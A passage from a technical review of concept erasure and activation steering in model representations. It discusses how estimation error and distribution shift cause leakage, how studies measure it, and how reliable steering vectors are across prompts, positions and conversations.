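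Exact means helped much less against the MLP. With LEACE on RAD-DINO, the MLP's score within diagnoses fell from 0.771 to 0.740 when the eraser used the released embeddings. With TC-LEACE in the same setting, the MLP still scored 0.655, and it scored 0.660 and 0.662 on the other two encoders. Better mean estimates help a little because a nonlinear attacker can also exploit a leftover mean gap, but most of the information it uses is not covered by the linear guarantee.

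He and colleagues also tested a method that uses the tube label of every released image and subtracts the difference between the class averages. For a binary attribute, this translates one class onto the other, like mean-matching steering with known labels. Within each diagnosis, it did worse than no edit, raising the MLP's score from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. The overall difference between the averages is mostly due to diagnosis, so subtracting it shifts every image with a tube far in the direction opposite to the diagnosis effect, which makes those images easier to identify.

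### Measuring the missing guardedness through the task

The offset gives another way to see how far guardedness fails on new data. If it held exactly, one could predict how much the linear detector loses. Suppose the detector's scores are normal with equal spread in all four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and that pneumothorax raises them by Δ standard deviations with or without a tube. The AUROC for treated cases against images with neither finding should then be

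Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where β is the association of 0.77. The 0.808 for untreated cases implies Δ/√2 = 0.87, so the formula gives 0.58. The measured value was 0.614, which means that LEACE had imposed only part of the offset on new patients.

The researchers' own prediction allows Δ to differ between images with and without a tube. The predicted loss from comparisons between the two kinds of image was 0.153, and the measured loss was 0.128. When they put into the prediction the gap that remained between the detector's scores for the two kinds of image on new patients, the prediction error fell to 0.002.

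In simulations with Gaussian data, where new samples come from exactly the same distribution, the same prediction was off by 0.003 on average over 27 settings, and never by more than 0.011, when there were 40,000 samples in 64 dimensions, or 625 per dimension. With about 31 samples per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029. Inserting the measured residual again removed most of the error, leaving 0.001 to 0.003. The simulations have no shift, so the shortfall can only come from estimating the eraser on too few samples.

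The radiographs had about 14 fitting images per dimension and the faces about 121. On the faces, the prediction was off by 0.002 to 0.003, but the loss was also small, at 0.011 to 0.014, so the prediction's relative error was about the same on both datasets.

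## Erasure on other domains, and how studies report leakage

The faces and radiographs in the held-out tests came from the same collections as the fitting data. In practice, people may also apply an eraser to data from other sources. Studies of such data can measure whether the representations remain useful or whether they leak the erased concept, but good results on usefulness do not imply low leakage.

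### Document embeddings on unfamiliar benchmarks

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, use LEACE to erase the source of texts in mixed document collections. When congressional bills and newspaper articles are clustered together, for example, the clusters tend to follow source rather than topic. The researchers fit LEACE on the same documents they then cluster or search, so the class means have no estimation error. Erasure works well on these documents. In searches across German and French summaries of Swiss court decisions, a multilingual embedding model ranked the matching summary in the other language first 18% of the time before they erased language and 75% afterwards.

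They then applied two erasers to new text from 16 tasks in MTEB, a standard collection of embedding benchmarks. One eraser, fitted on 2,613 documents, removes the difference between bills and newspaper articles. The other removes the difference between summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and from LexisNexis, a legal database. Of the 16 tasks, five are legal searches, three are news searches, and eight compare the similarity of two embeddings with human ratings of how similar the sentences are.

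The researchers tested two erasers with two embedding models on 16 tasks, which gives 64 comparisons of scores before and after erasure. No score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021. Two tasks could hardly have shown damage, because both models scored about zero or slightly below on them before erasure. The table gives the legal search results for the eraser fitted on bills and newspapers, measured by NDCG@10, which is 1 if the relevant documents come first and 0 if none is in the top ten. For comparison, the researchers also removed the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance in the fitting documents.

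| Task | MiniLM: before | LEACE | Component removed | E5: before | LEACE | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case documents | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.027 |
| Statutes | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.082 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.081 |
| Consumer contracts | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.018 | 0.720 | 0.712 | 0.022 |
| Corporate lobbying | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.012 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.012 |
| Legal summaries | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.011 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.018 |

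Removing one direction out of 384 seems unlikely to ruin MiniLM's searches. On the Supreme Court summaries, removing the first component left MiniLM's results almost unchanged. Something else in the baseline may have caused the collapse, so the baseline is a poor comparison for LEACE.

None of this measures leakage, because the benchmarks have no labels for the erased concept. A consumer contract, for example, is neither a bill nor a newspaper article. For a binary concept, LEACE removes only one of the hundreds of directions a search uses, which will rarely make the search worse. An eraser would probably pass the same test even if it had badly misestimated its direction, or if that direction no longer separated the sources in a new collection. Fan and colleagues had expected the legal eraser to help somewhat with legal searches, but only one task improved noticeably, from 0.197 to 0.218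 with MiniLM.

A leakage test would need a second collection with the same two kinds of text, such as bills and newspaper articles from another country. An attacker would probably detect some leakage in that collection even without distribution shift. If half of the 2,613 fitting documents are bills, the reference AUROC for estimation error alone is 0.71 with MiniLM and 0.78 with E5, which has 768 dimensions.

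In the study's set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, erasing the outlet did not improve the search for articles about the same event, probably because many outlets had only a handful of articles. LEACE moves the average of each class, here an outlet, to the overall average. If an outlet has only one article, LEACE moves that article to the overall average and deletes everything specific to it. If an outlet has three, LEACE deletes whatever their average contains, including a third of what is specific to each.

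### A changed association at test time

Holstege and colleagues tested erasure on biographies, with gender as the concept and whether the person is a professor as the task. The fitting and test data contain the same kind of text but differ in the association between concept and task. In the 75,000 fitting biographies, they varied how often the two labels agreed (a male professor, or a woman with another profession), from 50% to 90%. In the 25,000 test biographies, the rate was always 50%. At the strongest setting, the association β is therefore 0.8 in the fitting data and 0 in the test data. For each setting, they fine-tuned BERT on the fitting biographies, erased gender from its last layer and retrained a logistic regression for the task.

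A second experiment used toxicity as the task and language as the concept. With the association at 90%, 1,500 of the 1,666 English comments in the fitting data were toxic, compared with 83 of 833 in both German and French. The 800 test comments had no such association.

SPLICE again had higher task accuracy than LEACE, and in both experiments it also beat the orthogonal projection SAL. On the biographies, SPLICE's advantage vanished as the researchers weakened the penalty on the classifier's weights, as their theorem on projections with the same kernel predicts. Neither experiment included a probe for the erased concept.

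Other figures in their paper allow a rough estimate for gender. At 90% agreement, SAL left only 0.1% of the squared covariance between the representation and the profession label. Since SAL projects out the gender gap, the gender and profession gaps must have been only about 2° apart in the fitting data, and they had nearly the same length. If the effects of gender and profession are additive, as in the earlier model, the gender gap in the test data lies about 8° from the one that SAL removes, and SAL leaves about 2% of its squared length. BERT, fine-tuned on biographies in which gender predicts profession, seems to have encoded both in one direction. Removing that direction still removes most of the gender gap after the association disappears, but it also removes nearly all of the profession gap. A linear attacker could still use the remaining 2% of the gender gap if the data vary little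 along what remains of the gap.

Their experiment with Llama models comes closer to measuring leakage under a shift. The earlier figures on stereotypes and the words "he" and "she" come from 101 professions outside the 219 used for fitting. The researchers chose the test prompts so that a profession's stereotype score and factual gender score were uncorrelated. After LEACE, each additional unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 0.85 in Llama 2 7B and by 0.88 in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, where a factor of 1 would mean no dependence. Before erasure the factors were between 3.59 and 3.98, so the erasers removed the dependence and slightly reversed it.

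The reversal probably has the same cause as the offset in the chest radiographs. The log-odds of "he" over "she" are a linear function of the last layer, so LEACE makes them uncorrelated with the stereotype score on the fitting prompts. If the stereotype and factual scores are positively correlated on those prompts and the factual score still raises the log-odds, the stereotype score must lower them when the factual score is held fixed. This effect becomes visible on test prompts where the two scores are uncorrelated. Estimation error may also contribute, because 219 professions are few for a representation with 4,096 dimensions. The factor was below 1 for all three models and all three erasers, but these nine results are not independent because they use the same professions.

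Holstege and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task and concept labels. If only the frequencies of these combinations change, a fixed classifier's overall accuracy cannot fall below its worst-group accuracy, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies within each combination. Leakage has no such bound, because an attacker can train a new probe on the new mixture. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) separates the concept from the task before applying an existing eraser, which raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average at comparable leakage.

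Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, varied the association between the concept and the task label for a nonlinear eraser, Obliviator. It repeatedly trains a small network to make the representation statistically independent of the concept. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the concept was the tweet's dialect, which the dataset uses as a label for race. At a skew of 80%, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and at two later stages, when the best attacker's accuracy at predicting race had dropped to 65% and 55%.

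| Attacker's accuracy on race | No skew (50%) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between representation and race. That is right if the skew is an accident of sampling, but part of the loss would remain even with exact estimates. On data with an 80% skew and equally many happy and sad tweets, a sentiment classifier whose output is independent of race can be at most 70% accurate. An eraser that achieves independence on such data therefore has to discard sentiment information, and a larger sample with the same skew would not prevent this.

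### What the attacker trains on

Studies differ in which data the attacker sees. The table compares seven of them.

| Study | Eraser fitted on | Attacker trained on | Test data | Probe and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstege and colleagues, biographies | 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors | No attacker | 25,000 biographies without the association | Task accuracy, overall and in the worst group |
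| Fan and colleagues, bills and newspapers | 2,613 documents | No attacker | 16 benchmarks from other domains | Search and similarity scores |
| Akbari and colleagues, biographies | Biographies, 53.7% of them of men | No separate sample described | Test split of the same dataset | Best accuracy among seven support vector machines and three networks |
| Avitan and colleagues, text | 7,200 examples | The same 7,200 | 2,400 from the same pool | Small network, accuracy above the majority share |
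| Naowarat and colleagues | Training set of biographies | Development set | Test set | Linear probe, accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | 100 to 8,000 synthetic inputs, balanced | 2,000 others | 2,000 more | Logistic regression, AUROC |
| He and colleagues, faces | About 93,200 images | 23,300 images of other people | 32,400 images of other people | Logistic regression and small network, AUROC |

In *MANCE*, the paper in the fourth row, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) introduce a nonlinear eraser that moves each representation only in directions in which nearby natural representations vary. They compared erasers on 39 pairs of a language model and a concept (gender, sycophancy or safety). After LEACE, a network trained to predict the concept was still about 18 points more accurate on the test set than always guessing the larger class. Also removing the leading difference between the class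 covariances cut this margin to about 9 points. The strongest version of MANCE cut it to between 0 and 1.6 points, depending on how much damage to other concepts they allowed.

The study tests the attacker on new data but trains it on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the class averages equal in those data, so the attacker could learn almost nothing about a gap that remains in the population. That gap could be large. For the study's widest representation, which has 5,376 dimensions, the reference AUROC for a strongly encoded concept is 0.89 with 7,200 balanced examples. An attacker that compared the class averages of 7,200 new examples would reach about 0.81. The published figures may therefore understate leakage for LEACE, and perhaps also for the versions of MANCE that start with it.

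The choice of stopping point adds a second bias. For erasers that work in steps, Avitan and colleagues report the step with the lowest leakage on the test set, among those that do little enough damage. LEACE has only one step, so it gains nothing from this rule. This selection cannot explain a difference of 17 points, but it matters for claims that an eraser reached chance. Avitan and colleagues count a result as chance if it is within half a point of the majority share, which is 12 of the 2,400 test examples. Pure guessing between two equal classes would typically miss that share by about 24 examples, though a probe that always gives the majority answer would match it exactly. Akbari and colleagues are more cautious here, because they report the most successful of ten attackers.

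Even results on a dataset of the same name may not be comparable. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses about 176,000 tweets, balanced in both race and sentiment. In the version used by Akbari and colleagues, 37% of the tweets are in African-American English. An attacker who guesses the same label for every tweet can therefore reach 50% accuracy in the first study and 63% in the second.

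Accuracy can also hide leakage when the concept is rare. Suppose that 7% of the inputs have the concept, and that the attacker's scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes and an AUROC of 0.8. The best threshold gives an accuracy of 93.1%, while always answering "no" gives 93.0%. Leakage measured as accuracy above the majority share is therefore only 0.1 points, whereas AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is.

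### When a probe fails on its own training data

Akbari and colleagues argue that results on training data can be good evidence of erasure. They test whether an expressive probe can fit the data it was trained on, rather than relying on two-dimensional plots of the representations, which often distort distances. They write that a failure to fit is "stronger evidence" that the classes overlap. When they trained a network with five hidden layers on biographies at successive stages of erasure, its accuracy fell on both the training and the test data, ending near chance on the training data.

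This is compatible with the earlier point that a linear probe at chance on LEACE's fitting data is no evidence, because a probe's failure is evidence only if the eraser's construction doesn't force it. Each round of Obliviator ends with a step that makes the covariance between the new representation and the concept exactly zero on the fitting data, so a linear probe must fail there too. Obliviator has no exact guarantee against nonlinear probes, because it only reduces a kernel-based measure of dependence by gradient descent. A network's failure to fit the data is therefore some evidence that the method worked on that sample.

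Its implications for new data are less clear, because the eraser was fitted using the sample's labels. The earlier example with 500 inputs in 768 dimensions and coin-flip labels is an extreme case. After LEACE, a linear probe cannot fit those labels or the same labels with the two classes swapped. Unless the points are specially arranged, it can still perfectly fit any other labelling of the same inputs, even one that differs in a single label. The erasure is specific to the sample's labels and does nothing about the population.

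A useful comparison is therefore to train the same probe twice on the erased fitting data, once with the concept labels and once with those labels randomly shuffled.

| Fits concept labels | Fits shuffled labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The eraser has adapted to its own labels, and the result says little about new data |
| No | No | The probe cannot memorise this sample, so its failure is some evidence of erasure |
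| Yes | Yes | The probe may be memorising, and only new data can reveal leakage |
| Yes | No | The concept is still present in the fitting data |

The second row is the case that supports the argument of Akbari and colleagues. They acknowledge the problem of memorising, noting that in many dimensions some classifier can almost always separate a finite set of points, so the flexibility of the probe "must be chosen reasonably". They use hundreds of thousands of biographies, which also leave the eraser far less room to adapt to individual labels than 500 inputs do.

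A probe may also fail because its training goes badly. In one of their own tests, erasure with a single larger network left their usual network attackers at chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80% accuracy, so the information was still present. After they reduced the dimension of the same representations, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. A probe's failure is therefore stronger evidence of erasure if other kinds of probe also fail, and if the same training procedure succeeds on a concept that was not erased.

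In-sample evidence is strongest when it shows leakage. If a probe of limited flexibility recovers the concept even from the data used to fit the eraser, the eraser leaves the concept there by design, and fitting it on a larger sample will not help.

### What a leakage report needs

To separate estimation error from shift, a study has to report more than a score on a test set:

- Separate labelled samples for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and scoring it. All inputs from one person or one document should be in the same sample. If the researchers choose a stopping point or the best of several attackers, they need further data for that choice.
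- The dimension of the representation, and the number of examples in each class of each sample. From these a reader can calculate how much leakage estimation error alone would produce. If the eraser or the attacker treats groups separately, as with chest tubes within a diagnosis, the counts must be for each group, because the smallest one determines the error.
- A permutation baseline, which means retraining the attacker many times on shuffled labels and reporting the range of its scores. With 50 positives and many negatives in the test set, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.57 is unremarkable.
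- A test on a second domain that has labels for the concept, with an attacker trained on labelled inputs from that domain. Its training and test sets should be as large as those for the original domain, or the two scores will differ for that reason alone.
- The same test with an eraser refitted on the second domain, using as many examples of each class as the original fit, as a control for the effect of sample size.

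If the attacker's AUROC on the second domain hardly changes after refitting, say from 0.75 to 0.74, the shift in the mean gap is not the main problem. The concept may be harder to erase in the second domain with that many examples, or the attacker may be using differences that remain when the means are equal. Fitting the eraser on the second domain's test inputs, as He and colleagues did with their released embeddings, would distinguish between these explanations.

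## Steering with few examples and on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test erasure by whether a probe can still find the concept, but they mostly test steering by whether the model's answers change as intended, which does not require equal class averages. Steering studies nevertheless provide most of the evidence on how well steering vectors work with few examples or on inputs unlike the fitting data.

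Several studies use contrastive activation addition. The model receives each multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the answer that displays a behaviour and once by the answer that doesn't. The average difference between the two representations over all questions is the estimated mean gap δ̂ between the two kinds of answer.

### How many examples a vector needs

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed such vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun compared a reference vector from 500 pairs with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, drawing 25 subsets per size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity between the subset vectors and the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

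The speed depends on how well the pairs agree. Braun also divided the length of the individual differences by the length of their average. This ratio was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out. Let v be the total variance of the differences divided by the squared length of the true gap, which is roughly the square of Braun's ratio minus 1. By the same reasoning as for the residual gap (the formula is not Braun's), a vector from n pairs has a cosine with the true gap of about

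1/√(1 + v/n).

A cosine of 0.99 therefore takes about 150 pairs at a ratio of 2 and about 740 at a ratio of 4.

Steering vectors for whole languages stabilize with fewer examples. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, built such vectors for a competition on cultural knowledge by subtracting the average representation of sentences in all other languages from the average for one language. The corpus contains translations of the same sentences, so much of the content cancels out. They compared vectors from the first 100 sentences with vectors from 1,000, for 28 languages and six models. The median cosine similarity over languages and layers was at least 0.99. For the least stable language, the average over layers ranged from about 0.96 in the Aya models to about 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

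Arabic dialects are harder to tell apart than languages because they share much of their vocabulary with each other and with Modern Standard Arabic. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) fitted steering vectors on pairs of sentences, one in a dialect and one in the standard language. They recomputed the Cairo vector in two Arabic models, using between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs. At the layers they used for steering, vectors from 4,000 or more pairs were almost parallel to the one from 12,000. Vectors from fewer pairs matched it less closely, mainly in the earliest layers. The corpus has only 2,000 pairs each for Riyadh and Aleppo.

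### What a high cosine leaves out

In all three studies, the reference includes the examples in the smaller sample, so the two vectors share part of their noise. For a subset of n examples and a reference of N, the expected cosine is about

√((1 + v/N)/(1 + v/n)).

If the concept had no effect on the representations, the cosine between a vector from n examples and one from the full set of N would still be √(n/N). That is 0.55 for 150 of 500 pairs, 0.32 for 100 of 1,000 sentences and 0.58 for 4,000 of 12,000 pairs, whereas vectors from two separate samples would have a cosine near zero. The cosines that Braun and Al Ghussin and colleagues report are much higher, so their vectors contain a real signal, but the cosines overstate the vectors' accuracy. A cosine of 0.95 between the vectors from 150 pairs and from the full 500 corresponds to about 0.93 with the true gap, and vectors from two separate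 samples of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86.

Al Ghussin and colleagues deliberately nested their samples to isolate the effect of adding sentences. But someone with only 100 sentences needs to know how much the vector would change with a different 100, and measuring that requires separate samples.

A cosine also doesn't measure how large the error is relative to the spread within each class. Suppose an engineer fits a vector on 250 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every whitened coordinate. The expected squared error is then 4,096 × 0.2/250, or about 3.3. If the classes are Gaussian, an ideal linear probe could tell steered inputs from real target inputs with an AUROC of 0.90, even if the gap between the class averages is large enough for the cosine to be 0.99. The steered and target averages still differ in this case,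 although Al Ghussin and colleagues make a fair argument about the model's answers: a cosine of 0.99 is an angle of only about 8°, which matters less for their results than the choice of layer.

Convergence also does not test how a vector performs under distribution shift, because the subset and the reference come from the same source. Braun found that vectors converged fastest when the fitting prompts contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour but did not yet contain an answer. For most behaviours, 10 such pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference. The instructions probably explain much of this fast convergence. If the same wording recurs in many pairs, it adds nearly the same effect to each difference. Adding more such pairs would make the estimate of that effect more precise, but would not test whether the vector also works for prompts without the instruction.

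### Changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this question in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. To measure steerability, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and averaged the difference between the model's scores for the two answers at each strength. They then fitted a line to these averages and took its slope. A positive slope means the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour.

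They then added instructions for or against the behaviour, either in the system prompt, which sets the model's general task, or in the user's message. This gave four shifts:

| Prompt when fitting the vector | Prompt when using it |
|---|---|
| No added instruction | User's message discourages the behaviour |
| No added instruction | User's message encourages it |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | User's message discourages it |
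| System prompt discourages it | User's message encourages it |

Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Vectors that worked better on familiar prompts therefore tended to work better on unfamiliar ones too. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect survives, since it would be the same if every vector lost half its strength. Average steerability was lower under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. Part of the correlation also comes from behaviours that the vectors could not steer under either prompt.

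A second measure, relative steerability, captures this loss directly. It is the slope of the old vector on the new prompts divided by the slope of a vector fitted on the new prompts, which makes it the behavioural counterpart of the refitting test for shift. Tan and colleagues tried to predict it from the unsteered model. The vector tended to transfer worse when the model's average answers differed more between the two kinds of prompt, but the link was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They consider even this weak link a problem, because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

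Braun instead varied the prompts used to fit the vectors. The seven prompt types were different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples, and an appended answer. All vectors were tested on the same prompt format, which matched one of the seven types. Vectors fitted for the same behaviour with different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no type was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were generally easy with the others, and many of the correlations across datasets exceeded 0.8. For individual questions, the agreement between prompt types was much weaker and sometimes negative.

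These experiments confirm a central result of Tan and colleagues, that steering is unreliable even on familiar prompts. In Braun's tests, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and from 29% to 43% across the seven prompt types.

Braun disagrees with Tan and colleagues about the cause. They stress that a vector often works better when the desired answer is "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No". Braun sees this as one case of a more general problem: whenever the pairs' differences point in different directions, their average represents the behaviour badly. Braun also concludes that the model's representation of the behaviour matters more than the prompt's wording. The experiment supports this for the prompts used to fit the vector. It does not rule out the losses that Tan and colleagues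 measured, because Braun never changed the test prompt, and only Tan and colleagues tested vectors against instructions that oppose them.

More recent results on changed prompts are mixed. Elozeiri and colleagues could steer their models into a dialect whether the prompts were in that dialect or in Modern Standard Arabic. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the best layer for steering Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions was layer 25 when the prompt named the region and language, and layer 8 when it did not. Gains for a single region were at most about 1.5 percentage points, and some regions got worse. The language vectors had converged almost perfectly, so the gains were probably not small because too few sentences were used to fit the vectors.

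### Steering without equal averages

Braun's vectors with a cosine of 0.07 could hardly replace each other in matching class averages. If two mean gaps have the same length and this cosine, shifting by one instead of the other leaves a gap 36% longer than the original. The vectors can still affect the answers equally, because adding a small vector s changes the difference between the two answers' scores by about g·s, where g is the gradient of that difference. For example, two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.07 and the same g·s if each has a component of 0.26 along g and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other.

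Neither class average appears in g·s, so a vector can keep working on unfamiliar prompts even if the mean gap there is quite different, as long as the later layers respond to the vector in the same way.

The strengths researchers choose also show that they are not aiming for equal averages. For Egyptian Arabic in the model Fanar, Elozeiri and colleagues found that ratings of the text and an automatic dialect score both improved as they raised the strength from 1 to 5. At strength 5, inputs with the same average as the standard-language sentences would end up past the dialect average by four times the gap between the two averages. Al Ghussin and colleagues rescale each vector to length 1 before adding it, which discards the length of the gap.

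Equal averages do not guarantee the intended behaviour. At strength 1, each of Braun's vectors matches the averages of its own fitting pairs, but some of these vectors moved behaviour the wrong way on about half of the test questions. The direction g differs from question to question, so g·s can be negative for many questions.

Steering studies rarely report the class averages of new inputs after the edit. Braun plots steered representations next to those of the target class, but the steering vector was computed from these same representations, so their averages match by construction. A proper test would run labelled inputs in the new format through the model with the edit applied.

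### Confounded fitting data

Xenos and colleagues measured how much worse steering gets when most examples of a concept share a topic. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards open-ended concepts such as words related to fishing. They grouped the benchmark's instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

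The baseline vector runs from the average of all class means to the mean of the target class, so it is closely related to the plain difference between two class means. A language model rated the steered text on its use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the benchmark combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 2.

| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed mix | Cosine with topic direction, skewed mix |
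|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Covariance-filtered (CCS) | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Mean difference with the topic direction removed | | 0.583 | 0 |

The skew cut the mean difference's score by 46% and the filtered vector's by 12%. The last row uses the true topic labels, which an engineer would often lack. Its score is slightly above the mean difference's score on the natural mix, so the skewed examples still contained a usable direction for the concept.

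A cosine of 0.849 means that 72% of the vector's squared length lies along the topic direction. Because Xenos and colleagues fix the total length of the added vector, the component perpendicular to the topic direction, which includes the concept, has only 53% of that length. Nearly doubling the strength would make up for this, but would also add far more of the topic to the text.

The filtered vector comes from contrastive covariance steering (CCS). For each class, CCS computes a matrix of mean squares and products around the common centre, which captures both the variation within the class and its distance from the centre. It then subtracts r times the average matrix of the other classes from the target's matrix. The eigenvectors of the result with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the target varies much more than the other classes, and CCS projects the mean difference onto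 them. This discards the topic if the other classes vary enough along it. CCS needs labels for other concepts but not for the topic, and 5 to 10 other concepts provided most of the benefit.

By design, the projection leaves a gap between the class means on the skewed fitting data, where topic accounts for part of the difference between the classes. On new inputs where topic and class are not associated, leaving the topic out can bring the means closer together. Matching the means exactly on the fitting data would therefore have been a drawback in this experiment.

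Natural datasets seem to have similar problems. Without any planted topic, the same projection raised the AxBench scores of the plain two-class difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. However, Xenos and colleagues tuned r and the number of directions on evaluation prompts, and fixed settings lowered the scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points. They also warn that the matrices become unreliable when each concept has very few examples, so a plain mean difference suits small datasets better.

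Balancing the examples removes a known confound from the mean gap, but the confound may still influence the effect of steering. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" was the desired answer, so the letters should largely cancel out of their vectors. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the easier letter differed between datasets.

### Fitted at one position, used at another

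Even when the texts are similar, computing the steering vector at one position in the text and adding it at another causes a distribution shift.

| Study | Representations used for fitting | Where the vector acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The answer token after a question | The last token before the answer |
| Singh and colleagues | The last token of a complete text | Every generation step |
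| Xenos and colleagues | Average over all tokens of a prompt | Every generated token |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues | Average over all tokens of a plain sentence | Questions inside a prompt template |
| Elozeiri and colleagues | Average over the tokens of a sentence presented as the model's reply | Every generated token |

The test that Tan and colleagues call in-distribution therefore already includes a shift in token position. Braun suggests that this shift matters, since vectors fitted at the answer token point in quite different directions from those fitted just before it. The reason may be that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations.

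Singh and colleagues attribute part of their toxicity results to such a mismatch. They fitted the mean-matching translation and MiMiC on online comments with human toxicity labels, using GPT-2 Large's final-layer representation of each comment's last token, which reflects the whole comment. They then applied the maps at every step while the model continued 10,000 harmless prompts. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier.

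| Method | Highest toxicity per prompt, average | Rated toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| Further training on harmless text (DAPT) | 0.27 | 9% | 30.3 |
| Guidance from separately trained models (DExperts) | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values indicate more natural text. Both maps reduced toxicity without any training of the model, and MiMiC roughly matched further training. DExperts did better on every measure in the table. Singh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the shortfall: last tokens differ from the full set of positions where the maps act, and a linear edit can only do so much.

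Tokens in the middle of a text may differ from last tokens by the same displacement in both classes, which would disrupt the match between the class means under MiMiC but not under the translation. MiMiC still reduced toxicity more, so either this displacement did little harm or the benefit of matching covariances outweighed it. The gap between the class means may also change with position. Halfway through a comment, the model may not yet have processed the words that make it toxic, so the true gap could be smaller than at the end, and the translation would then overshoot. Refitting the maps on tokens from all positions would test this.

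Elozeiri and colleagues avoided part of the mismatch by placing each sentence where the model's reply would go and averaging over its tokens, so the vector came from the same kind of position where they later used it. However, people wrote these sentences, whereas during generation the model continues its own text.

### Guessing the source class

A model's representations aren't labelled as toxic or harmless during generation, so Singh and colleagues steered a representation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. This worked better for generation than using a trained classifier, possibly because a classifier trained on last tokens relies on details that differ in the middle of a text.

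Wrong guesses leave part of the gap even if the means are exact. If the rule selects a share a of the source inputs and, by mistake, a share b of the target inputs, the translation moves the two averages by aδ and bδ. The remaining gap is

(1 − a + b)δ.

The translation's effect on the gap doesn't depend on which inputs the rule misclassifies. With the 96.8% accurate gender classifier of Singh and colleagues, 6.4% of the gap remains if the error rate is the same for men and women.

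The nearest-mean rule can do much worse. For two Gaussian classes with identity covariance and means a distance m apart, it misclassifies a fraction Φ(−m/2) of each class, which leaves a fraction 2Φ(−m/2) of the gap between the means. The remaining gap is 62% of the original at m = 1, 32% at m = 2 and 5% at m = 4.

Predicted labels also make steering sensitive to shifts that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose that m = 2 and that both classes move by half the gap in the direction from source to target. With true labels, the translation would still match the means exactly, but the nearest-mean rule misclassifies half of the source inputs as target, and 52% of the gap remains.

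### Steering the model's own output

A steered model's input soon includes its own steered output, which is unlike anything in the fitting data. Xenos and colleagues measured this effect over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using five concepts and 30 conversations per method. They chose each method's settings on the first turn and left them unchanged. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

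| Method | Replies that express the concept | Fluent replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean difference | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

With the plain mean difference, the steered model expressed the concept as often at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, but by the end it was repeating itself. A test that measured only the concept would have missed this failure. The two steering methods used the same injection code, so the difference in their results must come from their vectors and chosen strengths. That difference may have grown over the turns because the model uses stored representations of its earlier replies to write the next one, and those representations also contain the edit.

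### Editing several layers

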